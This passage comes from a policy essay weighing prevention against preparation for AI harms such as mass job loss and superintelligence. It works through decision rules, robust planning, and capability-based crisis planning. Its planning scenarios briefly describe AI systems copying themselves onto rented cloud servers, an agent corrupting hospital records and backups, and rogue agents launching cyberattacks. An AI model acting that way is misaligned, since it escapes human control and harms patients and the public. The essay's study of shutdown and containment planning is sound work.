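Suppose she values that harm at a further 100 units, whether or not the country has prepared. The loss is then 200 for an unprepared country and 160 for a prepared one. Preparation still saves 40, so the threshold is still 7.5%. Prevention is now worth 12 units to an unprepared country and 9.6 to a prepared one. The expected total is 35 with preparation alone and 31 with prevention alone, so a government with only 3 to spend should now choose prevention.

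Two officials could therefore agree on the probability and on what each measure does, but choose differently because one opposes the outcome more strongly. The minister can't correct her with better forecasts. Her stronger opposition isn't a reason against preparing, though, because the extra 100 doesn't make preparation less useful. With enough money for both measures, the total is 28.4, lower than with either alone.

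### Choosing without a probability

Under deep uncertainty, people may not even know whether the probability is above 7.5%. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes cases in which analysts can say only that the risk of a catastrophe is between 1% and 10%. That range includes the threshold, so the official can't use it to decide whether to prepare.

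Some decision rules don't require probabilities. Robust decision making, for example, means looking for plans that do acceptably well across many futures. An older rule is minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the choice that would have been best in hindsight, and people who follow the rule pick the choice whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

Without the option of prevention, the official can only prepare or not. If the job loss happens, her total loss is 63 with preparation and 100 without. If it doesn't, her total loss is 3 with preparation and zero without.

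| Choice | Regret if the job loss happens | Regret if it doesn't | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't prepare | 37 | 0 | 37 |

The rule tells her to prepare, by a wide margin, and she has reached that answer without estimating a probability.

She would get the same answer about almost any threat. If mass job loss were replaced with an invasion from space that would do 100 units of damage, or 60 if the country spent 3 on shelters, the regrets would be the same, so under the rule she would build the shelters. If the chance of an invasion is one in a million, the shelters prevent an expected 0.00004 units of damage and cost 3. A government that applied the rule to a hundred such threats one at a time would spend 300 units, three times the damage any one of them could do.

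Minimax regret still relies implicitly on a probability. If preparing costs 3 and would save 40, the greatest regret is 3 from preparing and 37 from not preparing. The rule therefore favours preparing whenever it costs less than 20, half of what it saves. With two choices and two futures, this is the same cut-off as assuming the outcome has a 50% chance. That probability is far too high for an invasion from space and may be too low for some effects of AI.

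The usual fix is to apply the rule only to realistic dangers. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, writes that scholars of precaution seem to agree, despite their other disagreements, that the threat must be a realistic possibility. This excludes the invaders, but it means roughly judging probability again. Mass job loss from AI probably passes this test, though a detailed plan for one particular attack by a misaligned system might not.

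### Keeping a choice open

The analysis so far assumes that the official must make one final choice. In practice, she can often prepare a little now and decide about the rest when she knows more. The economics of irreversible decisions shows how to value that flexibility.

Courbage and colleagues explain the idea with a project that can't be undone. It pays 1 immediately, and later it either gains 3 or loses 3, with equal chances. Building now has a positive expected return of 1. If the developer can wait until she learns which outcome will occur, she gives up the immediate 1 but builds only if the project will gain 3, for an expected return of 1.5. She should wait, because if she builds now, she can't act on what she later learns.

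In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher applied this reasoning to the natural environment. Claude Henry reached the same result independently that year. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value", or more precisely "quasi-option value". The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and it exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility, and a chance to learn.

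Option value usually favours waiting, but when a preparation takes years to set up, it favours starting early, because waiting closes off the choice.

The official might instead spend 1 now on the legislation and the payment system, and the other 2 only if mass job loss is clearly coming. Her expected cost is then 1 plus a 20% chance of a further 62, or 13.4. That is 1.6 less than preparing in full, because in four cases out of five she never spends the 2. The threshold also falls from 7.5% to about 2.6%, so someone who thinks a complete scheme is a waste of money could still reasonably support the first step.

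The saving depends on getting a warning early enough to act on. If Ord is right that the uncertainty will last until the events happen, the official may never know clearly when to spend the remaining 2. Job losses might show up in employment figures while there was still time to expand a scheme, but a sudden loss of control over an AI system might give no warning, and a half-built response would then be worth much less.

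Campaigners for a ban can use option value too, and their version is closer to the original concept. A country that postpones superintelligence can still build it later, but it may not be able to go back once it has built it. This argument is weakest where it assumes that learning will continue during the delay. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher had information arriving with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If researchers learn to control AI mainly by building more capable systems, a ban would stop the learning it is meant to wait for. The case for delay is much stronger if they can learn enough from existing systems.

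Expecting to learn more later does not always justify more caution today. Courbage and colleagues describe a climate model by Ulph and Ulph in which a society that expects better information later may do best to emit more carbon now. The prospect of learning can justify either more or less caution when today's choices change the risks people bear in future, as choices about AI surely do.

### What precaution permits

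People who can't agree on probabilities often turn to the precautionary principle, the idea that a government shouldn't wait for proof before acting against a serious threat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, part of the principle's appeal comes from cases like asbestos, where regulators ignored the danger until it was proved, which was often too late to prevent severe damage.

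The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, holds that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for delay but leaves open which measures to take. The Wingspread statement, written by scientists, lawyers and campaigners in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

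Both statements are mostly about prevention, and a campaigner could easily extend the Wingspread version to AI by arguing that the companies, which propose the activity, should have to show that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it. But precaution can also include preparing for harm. The philosopher David Resnik's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, calls for reasonable measures "to prevent or mitigate threats that are plausible and serious". The minister can therefore cite him in support of wage insurance, as mitigation, and the campaigner can cite him in support of a ban, as prevention. He also expects the measures to be effective, proportionate and cost-effective, so the official would still have to do the calculations she was trying to avoid.

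Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a government that refused to risk any harm would have to reject them all. Banning superintelligence might push the work into secret laboratories or deny people new medicines, and allowing it might lead to catastrophe. Preparing for superintelligence might make it more likely, but an unprepared country will suffer more if it comes anyway. Placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity does not help either, because a preparation programme is itself an activity that might do harm.

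Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful because people notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more sharply than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Someone who pictures a hostile machine will therefore think that precaution means a ban, while someone who pictures a government caught by surprise will think it means making a plan. He considers it sensible to spend money guarding against a small chance of disaster, but he advises looking at all the risks at once, including those that precautions create.

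Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle in 2006 by limiting when it applies. He started from maximin, a rule that tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a foolish rule for everyday use, since it would have someone turn down a large gain to avoid a slightly worse bad case. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner argued that it makes sense under four conditions:

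1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely shaky.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The options that the rule rejects could turn out unacceptably badly.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Preparation for mass job loss fits these conditions fairly well if nobody trusts the 20% estimate. The worst-case loss is 63 with preparation and 100 without, and the country gives up only 3 to reduce it. The third condition is less certain to hold because it requires a guaranteed minimum that people can live with, and some would find a loss of 63 unacceptable too.

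It is much harder to show that a ban on superintelligence meets Gardiner's conditions. Opponents of a ban think the second condition fails, because they expect superintelligence to bring cures and wealth that they care about a great deal. Many campaigners for a ban think that no cure could make up for a risk of extinction. Gardiner's conditions don't settle that dispute, but they show that it is partly about values.

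Maximin also discourages spending on prevention. In the invented example, the worst case is 100 if the government does nothing, 103 if it spends 3 on prevention alone, 63 with preparation alone, and 66 with both. Anyone who looks only at the worst case will prepare but refuse to pay anything for prevention, even if it cut the chance of job loss from 20% to 1%, because only prevention that is certain to work improves the worst case. A milder form of this effect appears in ordinary economics. Courbage and colleagues report that in the simplest models, people who dislike risk more always want more self-insurance, but not always more self-protection, because self-protection costs money even when it fails.

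Unreliable preparation has the same problem. If the wage-insurance scheme might fail completely, the worst case with preparation is also 103, so under maximin the official should not prepare. Under minimax regret she still should, since the most she could regret about preparing is the wasted 3. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a similar example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, about a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake, but it might also harm the lake without saving it. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical and maximin favours leaving the lake alone, although people have defended both rules as the correct interpretation of precaution.

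It may be better to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion supports the precautionary principle better than a lack of probabilities does. It allows for versions of the principle that focus more, but not exclusively, on the worst case. An official who counted the job loss at twice its probability would prepare if the actual probability were above 3.75%, and would still see some value in making the loss less likely.

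### When preparation cannot reduce the loss

In the example, every argument for preparing depends on preparation reducing the loss from 100 to 60. If it doesn't reduce the loss, it has no benefit to justify its cost.

Extinction is the clearest case in which preparation isn't worth its cost. Suppose superintelligence kills everyone, and keep the loss at 100 for comparison. The expected total is still 20 for doing nothing and 17 for prevention alone. Preparation alone raises it to 23, because the country spends 3 and loses just as much, and doing both brings it to 20. The threshold probability for preparing was the cost divided by the saving, and when the saving is zero, no probability is high enough. The real loss would be vastly larger than 100, which would make prevention more valuable but not preparation.

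The other rules give preparation no more support. Preparing makes the worst case slightly worse, so maximin counts against it, and nobody who failed to prepare would have anything to regret. Keeping open a choice that wouldn't help has no option value. But maximin can't help the official choose among imperfect ways to prevent extinction either, since all of them leave it possible. The official has to estimate, however roughly, how much each measure lowers the probability of extinction.

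Wrongly believing that preparation works would do more harm than wasting the 3 spent on it. Suppose prevention costs 5, and the government thinks its plan would cut the loss from 100 to 60 when it would actually save nobody. The government calculates that prevention is no longer worth buying, so it relies on the plan. Its true expected total is 23, compared with 19 if it had bought prevention and had no plan.

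Courbage and colleagues describe a "dead-anyway effect", in which people already likely to die will pay more for the same reduction in risk, since they have less use for money if they are dead. A similar effect strengthens the case for spending to prevent extinction, because a society will miss the money only in the futures where it survives.

This argument doesn't rule out every measure that people call preparation. A tested way to shut down a dangerous system prepares for the arrival of superintelligence and, if it works, also makes extinction less likely. But the official can't justify a plan for coping after extinction, because nobody would be alive to use it.

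Most people who fear extinction aren't certain of it, so the official may still have futures to plan for in which people survive. Say she thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, and that 80% of those cases end in extinction. That leaves a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives and people survive. If preparation cost 3 and saved 40 in that world, it would be worth funding, because 10% is above the threshold of 7.5% (3/40). If she thought 90% of the cases ended in extinction, the chance would fall to 5%, and she should put the money into stopping superintelligence instead.

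## Choosing preparations that hold up across many futures

If the official has established that some preparation is worth paying for, she still has to choose which measures to fund. Governments usually start by predicting. They list the threats, rank them by likelihood and impact, and prepare for the ones at the top. Planners call this predict-then-act. Lempert (2020), who works on decision-making at RAND, breaks it into three questions: what future conditions will be, what the best near-term decision is, and how sensitive that decision is to the conditions. He thinks this works well when uncertainty is limited. A city, for example, can decide how many snowploughs to buy by looking at past winters. But Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that for problems like climate change, seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

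Britain based its pandemic planning on predictions, and influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, people without symptoms spread it, which the influenza preparations hadn't allowed for. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use the case as evidence against predict-then-act planning. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the prediction was roughly right in that the government expected a pandemic. The government's mistake was to build its response around one kind of pandemic.

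Planners can make a similar mistake when choosing scenarios. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had 15 national planning scenarios, from which the government derived a list of the capabilities it needed. Twelve of the 15 involved terrorism, so the list favoured preparing for terrorism over other dangers. Choosing those scenarios had much the same effect as forecasting that terrorism made up four-fifths of the risk. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the set also stayed fixed from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

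### Robust decision making, step by step

In robust decision making, which Lempert helped to develop, analysts start with plans and look for futures in which each one fails. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle in which planners set out the decision, generate many cases, look for clusters of cases in which their plans do badly, and weigh the trade-offs. They repeat the cycle until they settle on a strategy.

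Analysts still use computer models, but they use them to stress-test policies. Lempert describes running a model thousands or even millions of times, then searching the results for the conditions under which a policy fails. One of his examples is the Sacramento region's 2016 transport plan, which had to improve mobility while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases. Analysts searched for futures in which the plan would miss its goals.

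The official can do a small version by hand for wage insurance. She compares three options: doing nothing, funding retraining, and setting up wage insurance paid for by payroll taxes. She tests them against several futures, including one from RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, a report on a series of crisis games. In that future, AI replaces workers, and income-tax revenue shrinks just as demand for public spending surges. Payroll-tax revenue would shrink for the same reason. The table shows each option's total cost to the country in each future, including spending on the measure. All the numbers are invented.

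| Plan | No job loss | Slow job loss | Sudden job loss | Sudden job loss, tax revenue falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 100 | 120 |
| Retraining | 3 | 25 | 95 | 115 |
| Wage insurance from payroll taxes | 3 | 35 | 63 | 115 |
| Wage insurance from a wider range of taxes | 5 | 37 | 65 | 75 |

She decides that any total above 80 would be intolerable. Each of her three original options exceeds that limit in at least one future. Payroll-funded insurance works in an ordinary sudden job loss but fails when payroll tax revenue falls, so she revises it to draw on more kinds of tax, at a slightly higher cost. The revised scheme, in the last row, is the only one that stays below 80 in all four futures, although it is the cheapest in only one. A planner who had confidently predicted a sudden job loss with steady tax revenue would have chosen the payroll version and faced a total of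 115 if revenue fell.

Finally, she sets signposts, which are observable changes that will make her review the plan. She might decide to review it if payroll-tax receipts fall for two quarters in a row while the economy is growing. A signpost commits her only to a review, whereas an if-then commitment would also specify what she does next.

She still had to make judgements to use this method. She chose the limit of 80, and someone who could tolerate no more than 60 would find that every plan fails. She also chose the futures. If she added one in which superintelligence kills everyone, no form of wage insurance would pass, and she couldn't use the test to decide which form to buy. She can find a robust plan only if she has enough different options.

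Those options can include prevention as well as preparation. The official could test a ban alongside wage insurance, including in futures where other countries ignore the ban. Frelinger and Mueller come close to leaving prevention out when they explain their AGI Rideout strategy in a podcast from RAND (2026). They compare the transition to AGI to shooting the rapids, and Mueller says the government has "only limited abilities to influence" technological progress. He may be right, but that is a claim about the future, so a planner using robust decision making would test the strategy both in futures where governments can slow AI down and in futures where they can't.

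### Scenarios and capabilities for AI crises

In a paper written in 2026 as part of a taskforce on AI governance, Mengesha and colleagues adapt these ideas to AI emergencies. They argue that a government can work out what it would need in a crisis more easily than it can rank crises by likelihood. For example, officials can prepare for an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented cloud computers without knowing how likely that is. They can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the machines down.

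They begin with four classes of threat that the literature treats as especially worrying, and ask three questions about each, with two possible answers per question.

| Threat class | Questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Do few or many people have the capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Did anyone intend the outcome? Was the actor authorised to use AI this way? Did the AI act without human approval? |
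| AI-enabled biological threats | Did anyone intend the outcome? Was the actor authorised to use AI this way? Do few or many people have the capability? |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Did anyone intend the outcome? Do few or many people have the capability? Did the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each one. If several fit, they prefer the more severe. Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, though the paper gives 28 in one place and 29 in another. The grid is meant to keep the scenarios from clustering around one fear, as FEMA's did. The planners still have to make choices, which the grid makes visible, and the researchers acknowledge that a different team would have drawn a different set.

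Next they list 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target. "Contain" paired with "deployment", for example, means cutting off an AI system that people are already using. Raters then judge each capability in each scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates, and give two scores from 1 to 3:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for the capability?
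- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?
- **Effectiveness:** from 1, where the result is no different from doing nothing, to 3, where the capability changes the course of the crisis.
- **Externalities:** from 1, where using the capability costs only money and effort, to 3, where it does severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

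Mengesha and colleagues chose coarse scales because, with so few raters, they could rely on a rough ranking but not on finer scores.

### One capability worked through

The scenario and ratings below are invented, but the procedure follows the paper. A company sells an AI agent that many hospitals use to manage patient records. On Monday the company sends out a faulty update. On Wednesday the agent starts altering records at dozens of hospitals and overwriting staff corrections. By the following Monday it has also corrupted the backups. In the grid, this is a loss-of-control scenario with many users, tangible harm and no self-improving AI. The capability being rated is containing deployment, which here means ordering the company to switch the agent off.

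The raters first decide when the government would use that power. Starting from the earliest point, they ask whether the power is needed yet, whether a well-meaning government that held it would know to use it, and whether the order would reach its target. Nobody in government knows about the fault on Monday, but on Wednesday the hospitals are reporting it and the company can still switch the agent off, so the raters judge the capability as if the government used it on Wednesday.

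They give it 3 for effectiveness because a shutdown on Wednesday saves the backups. They mark it as necessary because the hospitals couldn't all disconnect the agent in time on their own. They give it 2 for externalities because the hospitals lose a tool they depend on and some patients wait longer for treatment.

To judge whether a government could improvise the shutdown, the raters give it until the last moment before the measure would become less effective or more harmful, which here is just before the backups are lost. If no law lets ministers order a shutdown and parliament couldn't pass one in five days, the capability fails the deployable gate, so a government that wants it has to build it in advance.

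The researchers also grade each scenario's severity as national, globally catastrophic or existential, and this one is national. They can now apply five decision rules, each suited to a different aim.

| Rule | What the capability must do in the scenario | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe harm | Pass |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe harm | Pass |
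| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at no cost beyond money and effort | Fail |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, with nothing to replace it | Pass |
| Worst-case | Help at least partly, with nothing to replace it, in an existential scenario | Fail |

The raters repeat this for every scenario, and the capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. An official who feared that ministers would abuse emergency powers might prefer the do-no-harm rule, which would move this capability down her list. She could switch rules without having the capability rated again.

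### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on only 13 of the 65 capabilities. They rated these themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and they don't hold strongly to the results.

Most of the rules produced a similar ranking. "Institutional mobilisation", which roughly means getting the responsible public bodies to act, and joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. If a fuller study confirmed this, a government could start on those capabilities before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The researchers suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis now and checking which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators already work, both of which are fairly cheap.

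However, the rules agree partly because of how they are defined. The no-regret conditions are looser versions of the decisive-only and do-no-harm conditions, so any capability that passes either of those rules in a scenario also passes the no-regret rule. The order changed under the decisive-only rule, which counts only capabilities that change the course of a crisis. Institutional mobilisation passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment passed in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination seems to help a little in nearly every crisis but rarely to change its course.

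The name "no-regret" is also too strong. All the scenarios are crises, so the capabilities the rule selects help in many different AI crises but not necessarily in every future. Mengesha and colleagues checked their library against five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of them, but most did not fit the world called "Slow Burn". The externalities score covers the cost of using a capability, not the cost of keeping it ready for years, so the official could regret an expensive "no-regret" measure that nobody ever used. She would still need to calculate costs as she did for wage insurance.

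Other results also bear on her decision, if they hold up. The raters judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. The gap between what a crisis demanded and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%). It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions can provide part of the response.

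Second, some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and a response missing any of them would fail. Preparing in stages suited wage insurance, but here it might achieve almost nothing until all the required capabilities are in place.

Third, in a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 capabilities was decisive or indispensable. The researchers suggest that their list may have a gap, or that the scenario is not a matter for emergency response. If the second explanation is right, an official who fears that one country or company will win the race should put her effort into prevention.

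### Adaptation and resilience

Crisis response comes late in the chain of events that leads to harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole chain, in which someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, people use it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Most work on advanced AI tries to control the development and the spread. The paper defines societal adaptation as everything a society can do after that, given which capabilities exist and who has them. The distinction comes from climate policy, where cutting emissions is mitigation and adjusting society to a changed climate is adaptation.

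"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrates all three with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets. To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company can train staff to spot the emails and limit who sees sensitive files. To remedy the harm, it can plant false documents among the real ones so that buyers can't trust the stolen files. Whether avoidance counts as preparation or prevention depends on the outcome in question. Hiding the contact details helps prevent the theft, but for someone who opposes the AI itself, it is preparation, because it only reduces the harm the AI does.

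Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, governments have to watch more developers, and eventually perhaps individuals. This argument is much stronger for older capabilities than for the most advanced ones. The first superintelligence might still need a project large enough for a government to find and stop, even if copies became cheap a few years later.

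Researchers often call a society's capacity to adapt "resilience". There is little concrete evidence about how well most resilience measures would work against AI. Organisations have long practised responding to cyberattacks, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are still immature. Measures can also fail because they depend on other systems. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

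*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) groups indicators of a country's resilience under vulnerability (how exposed it is), coping capacity (how well it can respond to a shock) and adaptive capacity (what it is doing to reduce longer-term risk). When Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data, they found specific weaknesses, such as poor stockpiling for health emergencies. But they couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. An official could use the framework to find gaps in her country's defences, but not to decide when to stop spending on them.

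*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to companies that sell AI agents. A company makes society more vulnerable when customers come to depend on its agents, and can make society more resilient by giving them tools to notice and undo mistakes. The researchers acknowledge the possible objection that talk of resilience makes technology look inevitable and shifts responsibility onto the people who have to adjust.

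### MacAskill and Moorhouse's preparations

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, focuses less on particular emergencies than on speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into about a decade, while people and institutions keep working at their usual pace. If history had run ten times faster from 1925, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

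They would leave many later problems to aligned superintelligence, which, if it arrives, could solve them better than we can. They would prepare now for problems that arise before it can help, and for those where the chance to act will close early. Power-sharing is one of their examples. The United States and China could each gain by promising to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will get there first, but the winner would have little reason to make that promise afterwards.

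*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* favours measures that improve decisions generally, because the problems ahead can't be predicted in detail. It recommends training civil servants to use AI, building AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, raising government salaries for technical experts, and agreeing in advance on an event that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. It also recommends that a few people become expert in each neglected problem, including the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

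MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that much of this preparation sacrifices little if the intelligence explosion never comes, and compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire. Their example is the if-then commitment, which needn't slow AI down unless something triggers it. The claim is also plausible for a handful of experts on space law. It is much less plausible for their proposal to ensure that data centres and chip production are spread across several democracies. That would be a very large industrial policy whether or not an intelligence explosion followed.

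### RAND's crisis games

RAND bases its recommendations for AI crises on its "Day After AGI" exercises. The economic report, which was the source for the official's shrinking tax base, covers 26 two-hour games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Each usually had ten to 16 players, among them former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia. A second RAND report covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, with five scenarios that include a cyber crisis and energy disputes in Europe and Korea. One scenario appears in both reports, so some games are probably counted in both. Girven, who works on the games at RAND, has described 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

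In nearly all the economic games, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They also worried that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND recommends that governments monitor the labour market in real time and approve in advance emergency spending that starts when job losses pass a set level. It wants them to test frontier AI systems themselves instead of relying on the companies' reports, and to plan how to deal with a dominant AI company. It also suggests piloting shorter working weeks and a universal basic income before a crisis, while there is still time to debate them.

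Games are good at exposing gaps and hidden disagreements. Predd and colleagues found in the Two Moonshots exercises that players' advice depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who thought it would give a decisive advantage to whoever got it first wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. It would be useful for an official to learn this about her colleagues in a two-hour game, whether or not the scenario was likely.

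The games can't show how likely a crisis is or whether the players' remedies would work. They also provide little evidence about prevention, because the designers assume it has already failed. Every scenario in the games covered by the second RAND report begins with AGI outpacing governance. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes four runs in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. Unsurprisingly, people in that position ask for more preparation. The 26 games also aren't 26 independent tests, since the same organisation designed them all and many of the players came from similar professions.

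Expert ratings have some of the same weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when no state has used a capability, the scores for whether it is deployable and effective are informed guesses. Asking more experts would show how much they disagree, but they could all share the same mistaken assumption. A government can test some of these guesses with a drill. For example, it could ask a cloud company to shut down a harmless test program and measure how long it takes to find the right person, issue a valid order and confirm that the program has stopped. A successful drill wouldn't prove that anyone could contain a superintelligence.

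### Sorting the measures

Someone who opposes superintelligence needs to know more about a measure than whether it helps in many scenarios. She can also ask whether it would be worth having if superintelligence never came, and whether it would make superintelligence easier, cheaper or more attractive to build. From her answers, she can sort the proposals into three kinds.

| Kind of measure | Examples |
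|---|---|
| Useful whatever happens | A lead agency for each kind of crisis, better disease surveillance, stronger cybersecurity, public experts who can test AI systems |
| Useful only if superintelligence comes | Rules for sharing its benefits between countries, plans to contain a superintelligent system that copies itself |
| Useful, but also likely to help bring it about | Building a national lead in AI, making the AI industry harder to disrupt, starting the intelligence explosion sooner |

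In the last example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an earlier start could spread the intelligence explosion over a longer period, making the fastest changes easier to manage. This makes sense for someone who thinks superintelligence is coming anyway and wants a smoother arrival, but someone trying to stop it would be helping the people she opposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest slowing the explosion through mandatory safety testing, which she could easily support.

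Which row a preparation belongs in depends on the outcome she opposes. If she is worried about superintelligence, emergency spending powers belong in the first row, because they would be useful in an ordinary recession. If she is worried about mass job loss, a scheme that pays out only when AI displaces workers belongs in the second row. Better disease surveillance, one of the capabilities that Shenk and colleagues list, belongs in the first row either way, because epidemics happen without AI.

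Whether a measure holds up across many futures can also depend on what a government does with it. Bernardi and colleagues see it as an advantage of adaptation that society can use dangerous capabilities more widely and developers can release powerful models openly. Better cybersecurity doesn't by itself bring superintelligence closer, but if ministers respond to the extra safety by loosening the rules on AI developers, they speed up the technology. The official could support the cybersecurity and oppose the looser rules, unless both are in the same bill.

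She can fund the measures in the first row without settling the argument about AGI if their everyday benefits justify the cost. To fund those in the second row, she needs at least a rough probability that superintelligence will arrive and leave people alive to benefit. Before funding anything in the third row, she also needs to know how much it would raise the chance of the outcome she is trying to avoid.

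## Checking whether preparing makes the outcome more likely

Subsidising a national AI industry could obviously help bring about superintelligence, but gentler measures might also make an outcome more likely. Wage insurance, for example, could make mass job loss more likely by changing how people behave, even though it doesn't build any AI.

Preparing for an outcome could make it more likely in three ways. The people at risk might do less to prevent it because they feel protected, which is crowding out. The companies that develop or use AI might take more risks because they expect somebody else to deal with the consequences, which is closer to what economists mean by moral hazard. Or talk of preparation might convince people that the outcome is settled, and they might stop resisting it. A government could find that only one of these applies, though critics often treat them as a single objection.

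### How large the effect would have to be

A critic who argues that preparing is a mistake because it makes the outcome more likely has to show that the increase is large enough to cancel the benefit of preparing.

In the invented example, wage insurance is better than doing nothing until the chance of mass job loss passes 28.3%. That chance starts at 20%, so the official can accept a rise of up to 8.3 percentage points.

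That margin is comfortable, but it depends on the numbers. The table changes one number at a time and keeps the cost of preparation at 3.

| Case | Chance without preparation | Break-even chance | Largest tolerable rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (loss falls from 100 to 60) | 20% | 28.3% | 8.3 points |
| The job loss is less likely | 10% | 11.7% | 1.7 points |
| Preparation works half as well (loss falls from 100 to 80) | 20% | 21.3% | 1.3 points |
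| A further 100 units of harm that preparation can't reduce | 20% | 23.1% | 3.1 points |

The last row describes the opponent who thinks mass job loss would take away people's independence, whatever the government paid them. She considers each extra point of probability worse than the minister does, so she should accept a smaller rise. If both of them learned that wage insurance would raise the chance of job loss by 5 points, he could reasonably go ahead with it even though she could reasonably refuse. For an outcome that preparation can't soften at all, such as extinction, any rise is too much.

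A second test applies when preparation replaces prevention. Prevention alone had an expected total of 17. If the government adopts wage insurance and drops prevention entirely, the chance stays at 20%, and the expected total is 3 plus a fifth of the remaining loss. That is below 17 only if preparation cuts the loss from 100 to below 70. Wage insurance passes because it cuts the loss to 60, which brings the total to 15. A weaker scheme that left a loss of 80 would fail, with a total of 19. For the opponent with the extra 100 units of harm, prevention alone had a total of 31, so wage insurance would have to cut the reducible part of the loss to below 40, but it cuts it only to 60.

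Prevention might also remain in place but stop working, perhaps because firms no longer take the incentives to keep staff seriously. The government would then pay 6 for both measures. Prevention was supposed to lower the chance from 20% to 14%, and the combined total stays below 17, the total for prevention alone, until the chance rises to 18.3%. Preparation could therefore cancel up to 72% of prevention's effect before the country would have done better with prevention alone.

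### Whether the people at risk prevent less

No published experiment appears to have tested whether preparing for AI reduces efforts to prevent it. The best-studied parallel is solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It would reduce the harm from warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether merely discussing it weakens the will to cut emissions.

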